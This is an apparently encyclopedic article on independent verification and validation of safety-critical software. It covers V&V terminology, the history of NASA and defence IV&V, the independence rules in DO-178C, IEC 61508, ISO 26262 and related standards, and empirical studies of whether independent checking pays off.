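# Independent verification of safety-critical software: reviewing code written by other people, by tools or by AI

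## What independent verification of software means

Independent verification is the checking of software by someone other than the people who wrote it. Engineers practise it mainly on safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure could kill or injure people, such as the programs that fly an airliner, set railway signals, shut down a reactor, brake a car, meter a drug into a patient or steer a spacecraft. The danger comes from the machine the software controls, and some machines have little backup if the software fails. The Space Shuttle, a common example in the American literature, could not fly during ascent or descent without active control from a pilot or an automatic system. That control depended on about 400,000 lines of code, according to *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a study by the National Research Council, which advises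 the US government on science and engineering.

### The basic terms

Suppose an engine controller contains a small function that receives a speed reading from a sensor and must reject engine speeds outside 800 to 6,000 rpm (revolutions per minute). The rule about which speeds to reject is a requirement, a written statement of what the software has to do. Its likely purpose is to catch faulty readings. If the sensor on a running engine reports 0 or 9,000 rpm, the sensor has probably failed, and the controller should ignore the reading.

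Verification means checking that software, or any product of its development, meets the requirements set for it. If a function must accept only engine speeds from 800 to 6,000 rpm, verification includes checking that it accepts 800 and 6,000 and rejects 799 and 6,001. Validation means checking that the requirements and the finished system serve the real need. If the engine idles at 750 rpm when warm, the function will reject valid readings even though it meets its requirement, and verification will not reveal the problem.

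The National Research Council makes much the same distinction, but adds that practitioners no longer try to separate the two and treat them as a single activity, "V&V". Authorities also differ on how far the checker may question the system requirements. Wallace, Ippolito and Cuthill, in a 1996 guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, hold that software V&V does not establish whether the requirements for the whole system are correct, only that the software requirements trace back to them. Easterbrook (1996), in *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes*, gave independent checkers the job of ensuring that requirements are complete, consistent and valid. A checker who takes the narrower view only compares the 800 with the figure in the engine specification, while one who takes the wider view also asks the engine designers where the 800 came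 from.

The two basic ways to check software are to run it and to read it. Testing means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A unit test exercises one function alone, such as a function that checks sensor readings. An integration test would show whether the code that calls this function responds sensibly to a rejected reading. In a system test, a technician might unplug the sensor while the whole controller is running. Review, in the broad sense, means people reading code or documents to find faults. An inspection is a stricter, planned review with set roles, entry conditions and recorded findings.

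Traceability means recorded links between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Following the links forwards from the engine-speed requirement should lead to the function and its tests, and a gap means that somebody forgot to build or test something. Following them backwards exposes code that nobody asked for. If a programmer had added a few lines that quietly return the last good speed whenever a reading is bad, those lines would trace to no requirement. Wallace and colleagues count the absence of such unintended functions among the main aims of V&V. The links also show what needs checking again when software changes. NASA managers had suggested cutting back expensive tests so late in the Shuttle's history. The physicist Richard Feynman objected, in an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, that even a small change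 to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

A criticality level grades software by the worst harm its failure could cause, and it sets how strictly people must check it. The civil aviation standard DO-178C, for instance, uses five levels, from A (the strictest) to E. The grade depends on how the code is used. If the engine-speed function only feeds a dial on a dashboard, a mistake in it is a nuisance. If an emergency shutdown relies on the same function to detect a runaway engine, the function gets the same grade as the shutdown. Wallace and colleagues describe how analysts find such cases. The analysts draw the system as a block diagram, trace each critical function through the blocks, mark every unit it passes through as critical, and concentrate further analysis there. They repeat this at each stage of development, because implementation details can make a harmless-looking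 unit critical.

### Why the author is not enough

The National Research Council points out that a developer who tests their own module is, strictly speaking, already doing verification and validation. This works well against slips, where the code differs from what the developer intended. If the developer of the engine-speed function types 60,000 instead of 6,000, a test with an input of 6,500 will expose the mistake.

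A misreading is another matter. Suppose the author takes "reject speeds outside the range" to mean "keep speeds within the range", which is a common enough operation in control software, and writes this:

```
if speed < 800:  return 800
if speed > 6000: return 6000
return speed
```

The author then writes tests, and works out the expected results from the same understanding:

| Sensor reading (rpm) | Correct result under the requirement | Result of the author's code | Result the author's test expects |
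|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rejection | 800 | 800 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 6,500 | rejection | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Every test passes. The comment above the function reads "limits engine speed to the valid range", and when a colleague asks about the second line, the author sincerely explains that it handles readings that are too high. The code, tests, comment and explanation all match because they all come from one mistaken idea. A dead sensor that reports 0 now produces a steady, believable 800 rpm, and the rest of the controller cannot detect the fault. More tests by the same author would not help much, since their expected results would come from the same mistaken idea.

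Someone who reads the requirement afresh has a fair chance of catching this in a minute. That is the basic case for a second party, and the standard of the engineering body IEEE similarly says that independence helps to detect subtle errors missed by "those too close to the solution". Arthur and Nance (2000) quote that passage in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, which argues strongly for independent checking. They also cite the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 view that V&V gives its best results when the checker works independently of the developer.

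The value of a second person's check depends on where that person's understanding comes from. The National Research Council says an independent team must form its own view of the problem without influence from the developers, and that this "fresh viewpoint" can find errors that developers' tests and quality reviews miss. In the example, a checker who starts with the requirement and writes down "6,500: rejection" before opening the code will see the conflict, but one who starts with the code, or asks the author what "reject" means here, may adopt the misreading. A checker who makes the same misreading unaided will not catch the error either, however separate the two people are.

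Air Force representatives told the Council's committee that independent teams had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that the mere presence of a capable team pushed developers to do better work. This testimony deserves less weight than a measurement would, because the Air Force had already chosen to pay for the practice. The representatives also described a drawback, which makes them more believable. They said that the further a team sits from daily development work, the longer its findings take to reach the people who can act on them.

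### Three activities that go by the name of review

People use "review" to mean a teammate's approval of a change, a formal inspection, or independent verification and validation (IV&V) by another organisation. Each would treat the faulty function quite differently.

Approval by a colleague is the everyday form of review. A programmer submits a change to shared code, and a colleague reads it and either accepts it or asks for corrections. In our example, the colleague sees three tidy lines, a set of passing tests and a description that fits both. Unless the colleague also reads the requirement, they can compare the change only with the author's own account of it. Such approval is quick and catches many slips, but it gives little assurance that the author understood the requirement correctly.

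Participants in a formal inspection normally have the requirement in front of them, because the entry conditions demand it. A moderator sends out the material beforehand and postpones the meeting if it is incomplete. One participant paraphrases the code piece by piece, and another records each defect so that someone can later confirm the repair. A person who has to say aloud "above 6,000 it returns 6,000" is likely to notice the mismatch when the written requirement is to "reject" such values. Still, all the participants may come from the author's own team and share the same manager, deadline and assumptions about what "reject" usually means.

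In IV&V, an organisation other than the developer, usually with its own budget, follows the software through much or all of its development. Independence comes in several kinds and degrees, and safety standards differ on how much of each they require. IV&V need not involve much testing. Zelkowitz and Rus, in *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation*, report that the Shuttle's IV&V contractor helped analyse proposed requirements, read the finished code and judged the developer's tests, but seldom ran tests of its own. Before a flight, its staff reviewed the reported problems and requested changes to certify that the developer had dealt with them adequately and that no safety issue remained open. An analyst working this way would find the fault in the engine-speed function by comparing the developer's list of expected results with the requirement, without running anything.

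This work is expensive, and the Shuttle team could not cover everything. Zelkowitz and Rus report that the team concentrated on the software for ascent and descent, the most dangerous phases of flight. IV&V staff often attend the developer's own inspections, but they answer to someone else and have formed their own view of what the software should do.

### How IV&V became an institution in the United States

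In the United States, the practice began in defence and space programmes. *Software Validation Study* (Brosius, 1973), an Air Force study of the software for the Minuteman III missile, called the testing of the programs "relatively unstructured, undisciplined"; Brosius worked for the company that had developed them. By the early 1990s most critical Defense Department projects used independent verification and validation (IV&V), according to the National Research Council. For the Trident submarine, one naval laboratory wrote software and a separate one checked it. NASA came to IV&V through the reviews that followed the Challenger disaster, although software played no part in that accident, as Greg Blaney, the head of the agency's IV&V programme, acknowledged on a NASA podcast. The presidential inquiry asked only for a panel to audit NASA's work on risk. The National Research Council convened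 that panel, which objected in 1988 to IBM both producing the Shuttle's software and carrying out its supposedly independent V&V. A committee of the House of Representatives took up the complaint, and in May 1988 NASA gave the job to another contractor, Intermetrics. Within four years the Shuttle office planned to end the arrangement to save $3.2 million a year. A new Council committee judged the development process inadequate without IV&V, NASA backed down, and the committee published its full report in 1993. In October of that year NASA opened a dedicated facility in West Virginia, now in Fairmont's technology park. NASA traces the programme to the Challenger inquiry and the Council's recommendations, but the 1993 report cannot have prompted the building, because construction had begun in the summer of 1992, according to NASA's anniversary notice. The facility started with the International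 Space Station and took on the Shuttle in 1997. It is still operating, and 49 of its staff became civil servants in August 2026, according to NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is*.

The question now applies well beyond these industries, because language models write much of the new code in ordinary software too. The person who approves a change is therefore often not its author, and has to read both the requirement and the code to decide whether the code meets the requirement.

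## How safety standards define independence

Safety standards that require someone else to check the software differ on whether that person can be a close colleague of the developer or must come from another department or an outside firm. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, has the most detailed vocabulary for these distinctions. IEEE (2005) set it out in an annex to the 2004 edition, which still matters because the US nuclear regulator endorses that specific edition. The current edition, 1012-2024, which IEEE (2025) published in August 2025, covers whole systems and hardware as well as software.

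### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Technical independence means the checkers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution. Their fresh viewpoint can expose requirements that the developers misread.

The condition also applies to tools. If the developers and the checkers test on the same engine simulator, and a bug stops it from producing speeds above 6,000 rpm, neither group will see a fault in the code that appears only above that speed. IEEE therefore expects checkers to use their own analysis and test tools. It allows them to share a compiler or simulator with the developers where a second version would cost too much, but they must first test the shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the software. Off-the-shelf tools with a long record of use are exempt.

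Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers. The checkers decide which parts of the software to examine, which techniques to use and what schedule to follow. They report to the developers and the programme managers at the same time, without needing anyone's approval. This prevents a manager who is behind schedule from steering them away from a weak module or holding back an awkward finding.

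Financial independence means that a body outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise, the developer can prevent the checkers from finishing their analysis without overruling them, by moving their money to a more urgent problem.

A chapter from the National Academies Press uses the same three dimensions. It calls independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V and describes it as freedom to work without interference or restraint. Under this demanding definition, an analyst who has never met the developers is still not independent if their manager can cancel the analysis.

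Few projects achieve all three kinds in full, and IEEE grades five common arrangements by how much of each they preserve:

| Form | Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation does the checking | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | The lead contractor, which also develops some or all of the system, chooses the checkers, and they report to it | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
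| Integrated | A separate organisation works side by side with the developers and comments on unfinished work | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff do the checking, preferably people who did not build the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff sit with the team and check mainly that it follows its procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

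Weaker forms of independence have advantages. Integrated checkers can report a problem while the developer is still working on the code, although they lose some of their fresh viewpoint by attending the developer's meetings. Internal checkers already know the system, but they share the developers' assumptions and tools, feel peer pressure and depend on a budget the development group controls.

IEEE associates the classical form with the highest of its four integrity levels, where an error can cause deaths or the loss of the whole mission, and considers the modified form appropriate for the level below. But the annex is only informative, meaning that it explains the standard and is not binding. According to IEEE, the obligation to use the classical form generally comes from regulations and other standards imposed on the system. The annex grades the forms by how separate the checkers are and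 gives no figures for how many more errors one form finds than another.

### Independence in airborne software

Most developers of airborne software use DO-178C to seek approval. It is not law, but the FAA advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way to show compliance with US aviation safety regulations. An applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective that applies at the software's level. An objective is a statement that the applicant has to show to be true, such as "source code complies with low-level requirements". For some objectives, the applicant has to do this "with independence".

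DO-178C requires only that the people who verify an item did not develop it. Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, explains independence this way, and the standard's own glossary gives much the same definition. The verifiers need not come from another company or department, so two programmers who share an office and a manager may check each other's modules. In IEEE's vocabulary, this could be internal or even embedded checking. It meets only the first half of technical independence, because it keeps the author out of the check but does not ensure that the checker brings a fresh understanding. The glossary adds a managerial requirement for quality assurance staff, who check that the team follows its approved plans. They must have the authority to ensure that someone corrects any problem they find.

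Under DO-178C, system engineers give the developers the system requirements for the software. The developers refine these into high-level requirements and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. Programmers then write the source code, and a compiler turns it into executable object code.

At Level B, where a failure would be hazardous, Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a reconstruction of the reasoning in DO-178C by two NASA researchers working for the FAA, list 13 verification objectives that need independence. They fall into these groups:

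- The high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and contain accurate algorithms (3 objectives).
- The low-level requirements pass the corresponding checks against the high-level ones (3).
- The source code complies with the low-level requirements (1).
- The configuration data loaded alongside the program is correct and complete, and someone has verified it (2). In the engine controller, this might be a file that holds the limits 800 and 6,000.
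- The executable object code complies with the low-level requirements (1).
- The tests have run every statement, have taken every decision both ways, and have exercised the ways in which components pass data to and control one another (3).

DO-178C is more specific about roles for the executable object code. Where independence applies, the person who writes code from the low-level requirements should not also write the tests based on them. This addresses the misreading in the engine-speed example, which passed every test because one person had written both the code and the tests.

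A tool may replace the second person if it performs an equivalent check and the applicant qualifies it by producing the evidence the standard requires before anyone relies on the tool's results. Measuring statement coverage is well suited to a tool because it involves recording which lines ran during the tests.

### Why published counts differ

Summaries of DO-178C often state how many objectives need independence at each level, but the figures differ. Rapita Systems gives 33 of 71 at Level A, 21 of 69 at Level B, 8 of 62 at Level C and 5 of 26 at Level D. Other summaries give 30, 18, 5 and 2. The second set is three lower at every level, which suggests that the same three objectives account for the difference.

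The likely group concerns certification liaison, the applicant's dealings with the authority. The annex to DO-178C sorts the objectives into ten tables, whose titles appear in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). Five of the tables cover verification, one covers quality assurance and one covers certification liaison. Holloway and Graydon find three liaison objectives, which are the same from Level D to Level A. They also find two quality assurance objectives at Level D, and no independence conditions on verification below Level B. Three and two make the five that Rapita Systems reports for Level D. If the liaison objectives explain the gap, the rest of the figures divide as follows:

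| Level | Worst effect of a failure | All objectives | "With independence", per Rapita Systems | Liaison | Quality assurance | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The 13 at Level B matches the number that Holloway and Graydon list by name, which is good evidence for the explanation. The lower totals are also the better guide to how much checking a second person does. Under the FAA's circular, if the agency opts out of the liaison process, the applicant may treat those objectives as satisfied once it has produced the required documents.

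The last column matters most to code reviewers. At Level C, where a failure is still "major", DO-178C does not require anyone but the author to read the code or write its tests. The programmer who misread "reject" could therefore verify the engine-speed function entirely alone. Quality assurance staff would check whether the planned reviews and tests took place, and would find that they had.

Level A requires independence for 25 verification objectives, 12 more than Level B. Two of the 12 are new at Level A. One is a stricter coverage measure, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and the other is a check that the compiled code corresponds to the source code. The other ten also apply at Level B, but there the author may do them alone. They include reviews of the software's architecture, test procedures and test results. At Level B,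 a second person has to write the tests for the low-level requirements, but nobody else has to confirm that those tests are right.

### The rules in other industries

Other industries name their criticality levels differently, and some reverse the order of the letters used in aviation, where level A is the strictest. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. EN 50716, which replaced the older European standard for railway software in 2023, uses the same scale. ISO 26262 grades car systems by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, and IEC 62304 puts medical-device software in classes A to C, with C the strictest.

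Nuclear practice has two main sources. IEC 60880 is the international standard for software that performs category A functions, the ones most important to a plant's safety. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.168, *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software*, endorses IEEE 1012-2004 with some clarifications and exceptions. NASA requires its IV&V staff to have technical, managerial and cost independence, which is nearly how IEEE defines it.

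The table gives the main rule in each case. All these documents also include conditions and exceptions, so project teams have to work from the full text.

| Rules | Who must be separate from whom | For which activity | At which level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (2011), aircraft | The checker from the developer of the item | Named verification objectives | 13 objectives at Level B, 25 at Level A |
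| IEC 61508 (2010), industry in general | The assessor from those responsible for the work, as an independent person, department or organisation | Functional safety assessment | Person at SIL 1; person or department at SIL 2; department or organisation at SIL 3; organisation at SIL 4 |
| ISO 26262 (2018), cars | I0 and I1: a person other than the author. I2: someone outside the author's team, with a different direct superior. I3: someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product | "Confirmation measures": reviews of key safety documents, safety audits and safety assessment | For the safety assessment, I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D |
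| EN 50716 (2023), rail | The verifier from the designers and programmers; the assessor from the project | Verification and assessment | Strictest at SIL 3 and 4 |
| IEC 60880 (2006), nuclear power | The verification team and its management from the development team | Software verification | Category A functions |
| Regulatory Guide 1.168, US nuclear power | As in IEEE 1012-2004, subject to the regulator's changes | Verification and validation | Safety systems of nuclear power plants |
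| IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015), medical devices | No separation required | The author may verify their own work | Classes A to C |
| NASA | The IV&V agent from the developer | Independent assessment of the software, with the riskiest functions first | The agency's highest-priority projects and others that it selects |

ISO 26262 recommends a measure at I0 and requires it at I1, but in either case someone other than the author carries it out. Where IEC 61508 offers a choice between two degrees of independence, the greater one is more appropriate if the developers have little experience with similar designs or if the design is complex or new.

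The meaning of the other columns depends on the activity column. In IEC 61508, the scale from person to organisation applies to functional safety assessment. An assessor judges whether the system as a whole has achieved the safety it needs, largely by examining the project's evidence. The assessor may sample the code but need not read it line by line. The statement that "SIL 4 requires an independent organisation" is therefore true of the final judgement, but it does not mean that outsiders have checked each function against its requirement. The I0 to I3 scale for cars likewise covers confirmation measures, not everyday source code review.

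DO-178C, by contrast, requires very little separation between people but applies it to particular checks, including the comparison of source code with low-level requirements. At Level B, a colleague of the programmer has to make the comparison that exposes the misread engine-speed rule. An assessor from another organisation, working under IEC 61508, would be free of the programmer's manager and deadlines but might never open the file containing the mistake. IEC 60880 combines the two protections by requiring the verification work itself to be done by a team with different people and separate management from the developers.

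The medical software standard, IEC 62304, stands out for having no independence rule, even for class C software, whose failure could kill. A manufacturer may impose one, and a regulator may ask for it, but a claim that software complies with IEC 62304 does not show whether a second person looked at the code.

### The reasoning behind DO-178C

A list of required checks does not explain why those checks are enough. Holloway and Graydon tried to recover the explanation for DO-178C by rewriting the standard as an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a conclusion about a system. The conclusion here is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Each step also needs a warrant, the reason why the evidence supports the claim. They kept to the wording of DO-178C and its official companion volume of explanations, DO-248C, and did not invent a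 reason where neither gave one. The FAA's former chief scientist for software criticised their early drafts, and nobody at two public presentations expressed strong doubts that the result was faithful to the original.

They found that most objectives belong to one of two arguments. The main argument is about the software, for example that the object code satisfies the high-level requirements. The confidence argument is about whether the evidence for such claims should be believed, and it includes the independence conditions. Level B adds six objectives to the main argument, such as the compatibility of requirements with the target computer. Level A keeps the same main argument as Level B and adds only to the confidence argument.

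So the developer of a Level A flight control program makes no larger claim about it than the developer of a Level B program, but has to give stronger reasons for believing the claim. The same thinking makes sense for a second reader. The reader may improve the code by finding a defect, but even a reader who finds nothing gives other people more reason to trust the unchanged code, provided that the reader would probably have noticed a defect.

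The search for warrants mostly failed. At Level D, for example, the applicant must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace back to them. Neither document explains why these checks suffice at Level D, or why Level C adds three more, so Holloway and Graydon could only write that meeting the objectives is sufficient. DO-248C offers slightly more on independence, asserting that it can be effective but not demonstrating it.

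The objectives may still have good reasons behind them. The researchers' rule against guessing makes the gap look as wide as possible, and they report that the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were needed. Its members agreed much less about the specific reasons, and least of all about why an objective belongs at one level and not another. Some of the disagreements were intense when they tried to write a full rationale.

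Holloway and Graydon suspect that the missing reasons contribute to the differences applicants notice between assessors. The missing reasons also make it difficult to replace a human review with something else. DO-178C lets an applicant propose activities other than the ones it describes, as long as the objectives are met and the authority agrees. But the applicant has to show that the replacement serves the same purpose as the review, and for many objectives nobody has written down what that purpose is.

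### Correct code and safe requirements

The reconstruction also revealed an assumption that is easy to miss in the original text. DO-178C draws a conclusion about safety from evidence only of correctness, meaning agreement between the code and its requirements. Correct code is not always safe, as the engine that idles at 750 rpm showed. Even at Level A, the independent people who check the requirements, code, tests and test results could all truthfully report that an unsafe function meets its system requirement.

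Holloway and Graydon accept inferring safety from correctness in aviation because a separate safety process accompanies software development. Safety engineers study the aircraft's hazards, and system engineers write the requirements that the software must meet. Software developers must send any requirements they add during design back for a safety assessment. If the resulting requirements cover everything needed for safety, code that meets them is safe. However, DO-178C helps developers implement the requirements correctly even when the requirements are wrong.

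Independent checkers are particularly likely to miss omitted requirements. DO-178C has objectives for showing that requirements are consistent, verifiable and traceable, but Holloway and Graydon found none that directly requires showing that they are complete. If nobody wrote a requirement for what the controller should do after ten rejected readings in a row, the independent checker has nothing to compare that part of the code with, and may pass it without noticing that anything is missing.

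The same safety process also sets the software's level, which determines how much independent checking is required. If analysts wrongly assign Level D to a function that could bring down the aircraft, none of Level A's 25 independent verification objectives apply, and the developers can comply fully with DO-178C without a second person reading the code.

Holloway and Graydon doubt whether safety assessment and software development can remain separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions and the connections between the two multiply. They also warn other industries against borrowing DO-178C by itself. In many of those industries, software developers write their own requirements, so the checkers confirm that the software behaves as required, but nobody outside the team has judged whether that behaviour is safe.

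## What independent teams have been measured to achieve

Few people have measured how much independent checking improves software. The obvious method is to build the same software twice, with and without an independent team checking it, but hardly anyone can afford to do that with flight software. The main comparisons of roughly this kind come from a NASA centre and a university. Most other figures are estimates from projects that had an independent team but no similar project without one for comparison.

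These studies test an argument about cost as well as quality. Errors become more expensive to correct as more work is built on them. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) quotes a scale that Barry Boehm published in 1981 for large projects. On that scale, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during requirements work costs 5 in preliminary design, 20 in coding, 40 in system testing and 100 in operation.

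An independent team could pay for itself if it finds enough errors early, when they are easier to fix. Suppose an engine controller is specified to reject speeds below 800 rpm, but the engine idles at 750. If an independent checker questions this at the start, someone only has to change one number in one document. If a mechanic discovers the problem after delivery, the developer has to change the requirement, the code and the tests, repeat the verification and install the new version on every engine.

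### The trial at Goddard

The Software Engineering Laboratory at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center recorded working hours and errors on software that supported satellites from the ground. *Methodology Evaluation* (Page, 1981) compared four projects that Page's employer, Computer Sciences Corporation, had developed for Goddard. The two projects from 1978 had no independent team, and the two that began in October 1979 had one. All four belonged to a group of 12 similar projects, which averaged 57,000 lines of new code, mostly in FORTRAN, and eight staff-years of work.

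The independent team checked the requirements and the design, ran its own system tests, and reported everything it found without fixing any of it. The team averaged 1.1 full-time people and peaked at three, and its work added 16 to 18% to the development effort. Its members came from another part of the same company, so in IEEE's terms this was probably internal checking, one of the weaker forms.

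Page stated an expected result for each of seven measures. In the table, acceptance testing is the last round of tests before the software goes to the people who maintain it. The relative cost of correcting late errors is their share of all correction effort divided by their share of all errors, so the value for an average error is 1.

| Measure | Expected with an independent team | Result |
|---|---|---|
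| Requirements errors, as a share of recorded errors | Half the earlier projects' share | 84 to 90% lower |
| Design errors involving several components, as a share of design errors | Half the earlier share | 26% and 23%, against 23% and 18% earlier |
| Relative cost of correcting errors found after acceptance testing began | 20 to 25% lower | 2.88 and 2.76, against 2.78 and 2.76 earlier |
| System and acceptance testing, as a share of development cost | Lower, and ideally below the 29% average | 26.6% and 31.1%, both lower than earlier |
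| Errors found after acceptance testing began, as a share of all errors | Half the earlier share | 15.6% and 17.5%, against 18.2% and 23.0% earlier |
| Errors per thousand lines in operation | Below the average of 0.5 to 0.6 | Above average on both projects |
| Developers' own effort per thousand lines | No more than the average of 1.7 staff-months | 2.2 staff-months |

The fall in requirements errors is large, but the evidence for it is indirect. The laboratory only began recording errors when coding began, so any that the independent team caught during design were not recorded. Fewer requirements errors turned up later, as would be expected if the team was removing them earlier. The developers also had very few late surprises about what the software had to do.

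The team had little visible effect on anything else. Page had expected it to catch design errors that crossed component boundaries, because design reviews examine interfaces more closely than the details of single routines. It did not, and the finished software was no more reliable. Page's percentages imply about 0.9 errors in operation per thousand lines for one of the projects with an independent team, and 0.3 for one of those without. These were different programs, so the team should not be blamed for the gap, but the figures show no sign of an improvement.

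Together, the two later projects took about 85% more effort than the two earlier ones. The earlier two took less effort than was typical of their kind, so this comparison makes the method look worse than one with the whole group would. Adding 17% for the independent team to the developers' 2.2 staff-months gives about 2.6 staff-months per thousand lines, roughly 50% above the group's average of 1.7. More than half of that excess was extra work by the developers. Page had expected them to spend about 10% more effort from dealing with the independent team, but they spent about 30% more. Page attributes this to the interaction "and some other problems" without separating the two.

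### Why the Goddard team did not pay for itself

Page blamed inexperience for part of the result. Goddard had not used an independent team on this kind of software before, and the people involved made many mistakes. In Page's experience with other methods, a group learns what suits it at about the third attempt.

Working conditions made the project harder. The developers had low priority on computers that also ran satellite operations, and they lost an estimated 20 to 40% of their scheduled sessions to breakdowns and launch delays. They were already at odds with the requirements analysts, the acceptance testers and the computer operators. The independent team was at odds with the same groups and with the developers, and the manager who oversaw both teams had twice as many complaints and conflicts to settle.

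Some friction like this may be normal. *Anticipating and Mitigating the Professional Challenge to Independent Verification and Validation* (1998), a report from Virginia Tech, describes four phases of the professional challenge that independent teams face: denial, anger, cooperation and dependence. On a first project lasting little more than a year, a team could easily spend most of its time in the first two phases.

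Page also thought the projects were too small. With an independent team equal to about 15% of the development effort, Page expected the method to become cost-effective on projects of 10 to 12 staff-years and to save money on larger ones. Page put the threshold at 5 to 6 staff-years for flight software, which has to be more reliable. These figures are judgements that could not be tested on the four projects.

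The team at Goddard was unlikely from the start to save as much as it cost by finding errors earlier. An error found in operation took roughly 7 to 10 times as much effort to correct as one found in coding and unit testing. But Page calculated that moving all the error correction from the testing phases back into coding would save only about 7.5% of the development cost, half of what the team was expected to cost. Far less correction moved in practice, as the share of errors found after acceptance testing began fell by only about four percentage points. At Page's relative costs, that saves around 9% of the effort spent on corrections, which is only part of the development effort.

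The rest of the saving would have had to come from maintenance. Page notes that maintaining a system used for more than a year or two usually costs 30 to 100% of its development price. For these four satellite programs the figure was about 15%, so even a large improvement in quality would have saved little. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, a later account of the trial, limits the negative result to "these cases". This is sensible, since a reactor protection system may stay in service for decades.

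### Two groups with the same requirements

The programs in the Goddard comparison differed from one another and came from different years. In autumn 1995, researchers at Virginia Tech avoided those differences by giving two development groups the same requirements and assigning an independent team to only one of them. NASA's Langley Research Center paid for the study. *An Assessment of SEES Based on Operational Experiences* (Arthur and Groener, 1997) reports that the study used a modified form of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES), a US Army method for independent checking. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) is the journal account.

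The results were much better than Goddard's. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) reports that the group with the independent team detected errors earlier and took significantly less time, on average, to remove them. Its finished system was also substantially more robust in a test of correct operation. Arthur and Nance report that the group found errors a full phase earlier and needed half as much effort to remove them. They also found that the group's development process varied less and its documentation was better, which they credit to the independent team's insistence that the developers resolve every anomaly it noted.

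The researchers also report a statistical analysis, but there was only one group of each kind, however many errors each group made. A test on the individual errors can show that the two groups differed, but not whether the independent team caused the difference or one group simply had better programmers. *A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997) calls the work a quasi-experiment, meaning a comparison that lacks the full controls of an experiment, and presents it as a proof of concept for a true experiment that would cost much more.

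According to Arthur and Nance, the group without the independent team checked its own work. In that respect, their study comes closer than Goddard's to isolating the effect of independence. However, an extra team may also bring extra hours of checking, and the group without one might have found more errors sooner if its own members had been given those hours.

The lead researcher was not neutral about independent verification. *Independent Verification and Validation* (Arthur and Nance, 1996) called the practice "a powerful tool" and asked whether it was a missing link in simulation work. It appeared in the same year as the first report on the experiment, *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996). Page's interests were more mixed, because Computer Sciences Corporation had supplied the independent team, which makes a frank account of the team's failure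 more believable, but had also supplied the developers whom the team slowed down.

### Estimates of savings on larger projects

The most favourable cost figures come from a 1981 study by J. W. Radatz for the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, which Wallace and Fujii summarise in *Software Verification and Validation* (1989). Radatz examined four military programs of 90,000 to 176,000 lines, for uses such as missile tracking and avionics. Each took 2.5 to 4 years to develop and had an independent team of 5 to 12 people. The teams reported 1,259 discrepancies in all, and more than 85% of the errors affected reliability and maintainability. Depending on the project, the teams detected 50 to 89% of the errors before development testing began.

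Radatz estimated the savings by taking the programmer hours that would have gone into finding each error and subtracting the time the developers spent evaluating the independent team's report of it. The net saving was 1.3 to 6.1 hours per error. On projects where the team began work during the requirements phase, the savings were 92 to 180% of the team's cost. Where it began at coding, they were 20 to 28%, so the customer still paid about three-quarters of the cost in return for whatever extra safety the team provided.

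No comparable project went without an independent team, so the savings are estimated on the assumption that programmers would otherwise have found the same errors themselves, only later. If they would never have found a particular error, the team saved them no time searching for it, but finding it mattered more for safety.

The comparison between early and late starts also had only two projects on each side. Wallace and Fujii classify one of the four inconsistently, first listing it as starting at the testing phase and then counting it among those that started at coding. They conclude that the benefits of early detection outweigh the cost, although the Goddard trial, the other study they discuss, found the opposite. They point out that the largest project in the Goddard trial was just over half the size of Radatz's smallest.

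Neal and colleagues looked for the same effect in a Space Shuttle system that updated flight settings on the day of launch. They counted 695 errors in nine components, using 100 issue reports from Intermetrics, the IV&V contractor. Five of the components had gone through the usual stages of development, with documents for the contractor to review at each stage. The contractor found 170 errors in these five, 88% of them before coding began. The other four components lacked some or all of the early documents. The contractor found 525 errors in these four, only 25% of them before coding and 71% during it.

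This is good evidence that an independent team needs to receive the project's documents, since it cannot find mistakes in requirements it never sees. Neal and colleagues' data cannot support their further conclusion that IV&V reduced the system's lifetime cost. They had no cost figures and no ranking of the errors by severity, and they inferred the savings from older studies.

They also treat the small number of errors found in system testing, 18 of the 695, as a sign that few were left. But they counted only the errors that Intermetrics found, so Intermetrics may equally have found few at that stage while the developers' testers found many. One of the four authors, Dan McCaugherty, worked for Intermetrics.

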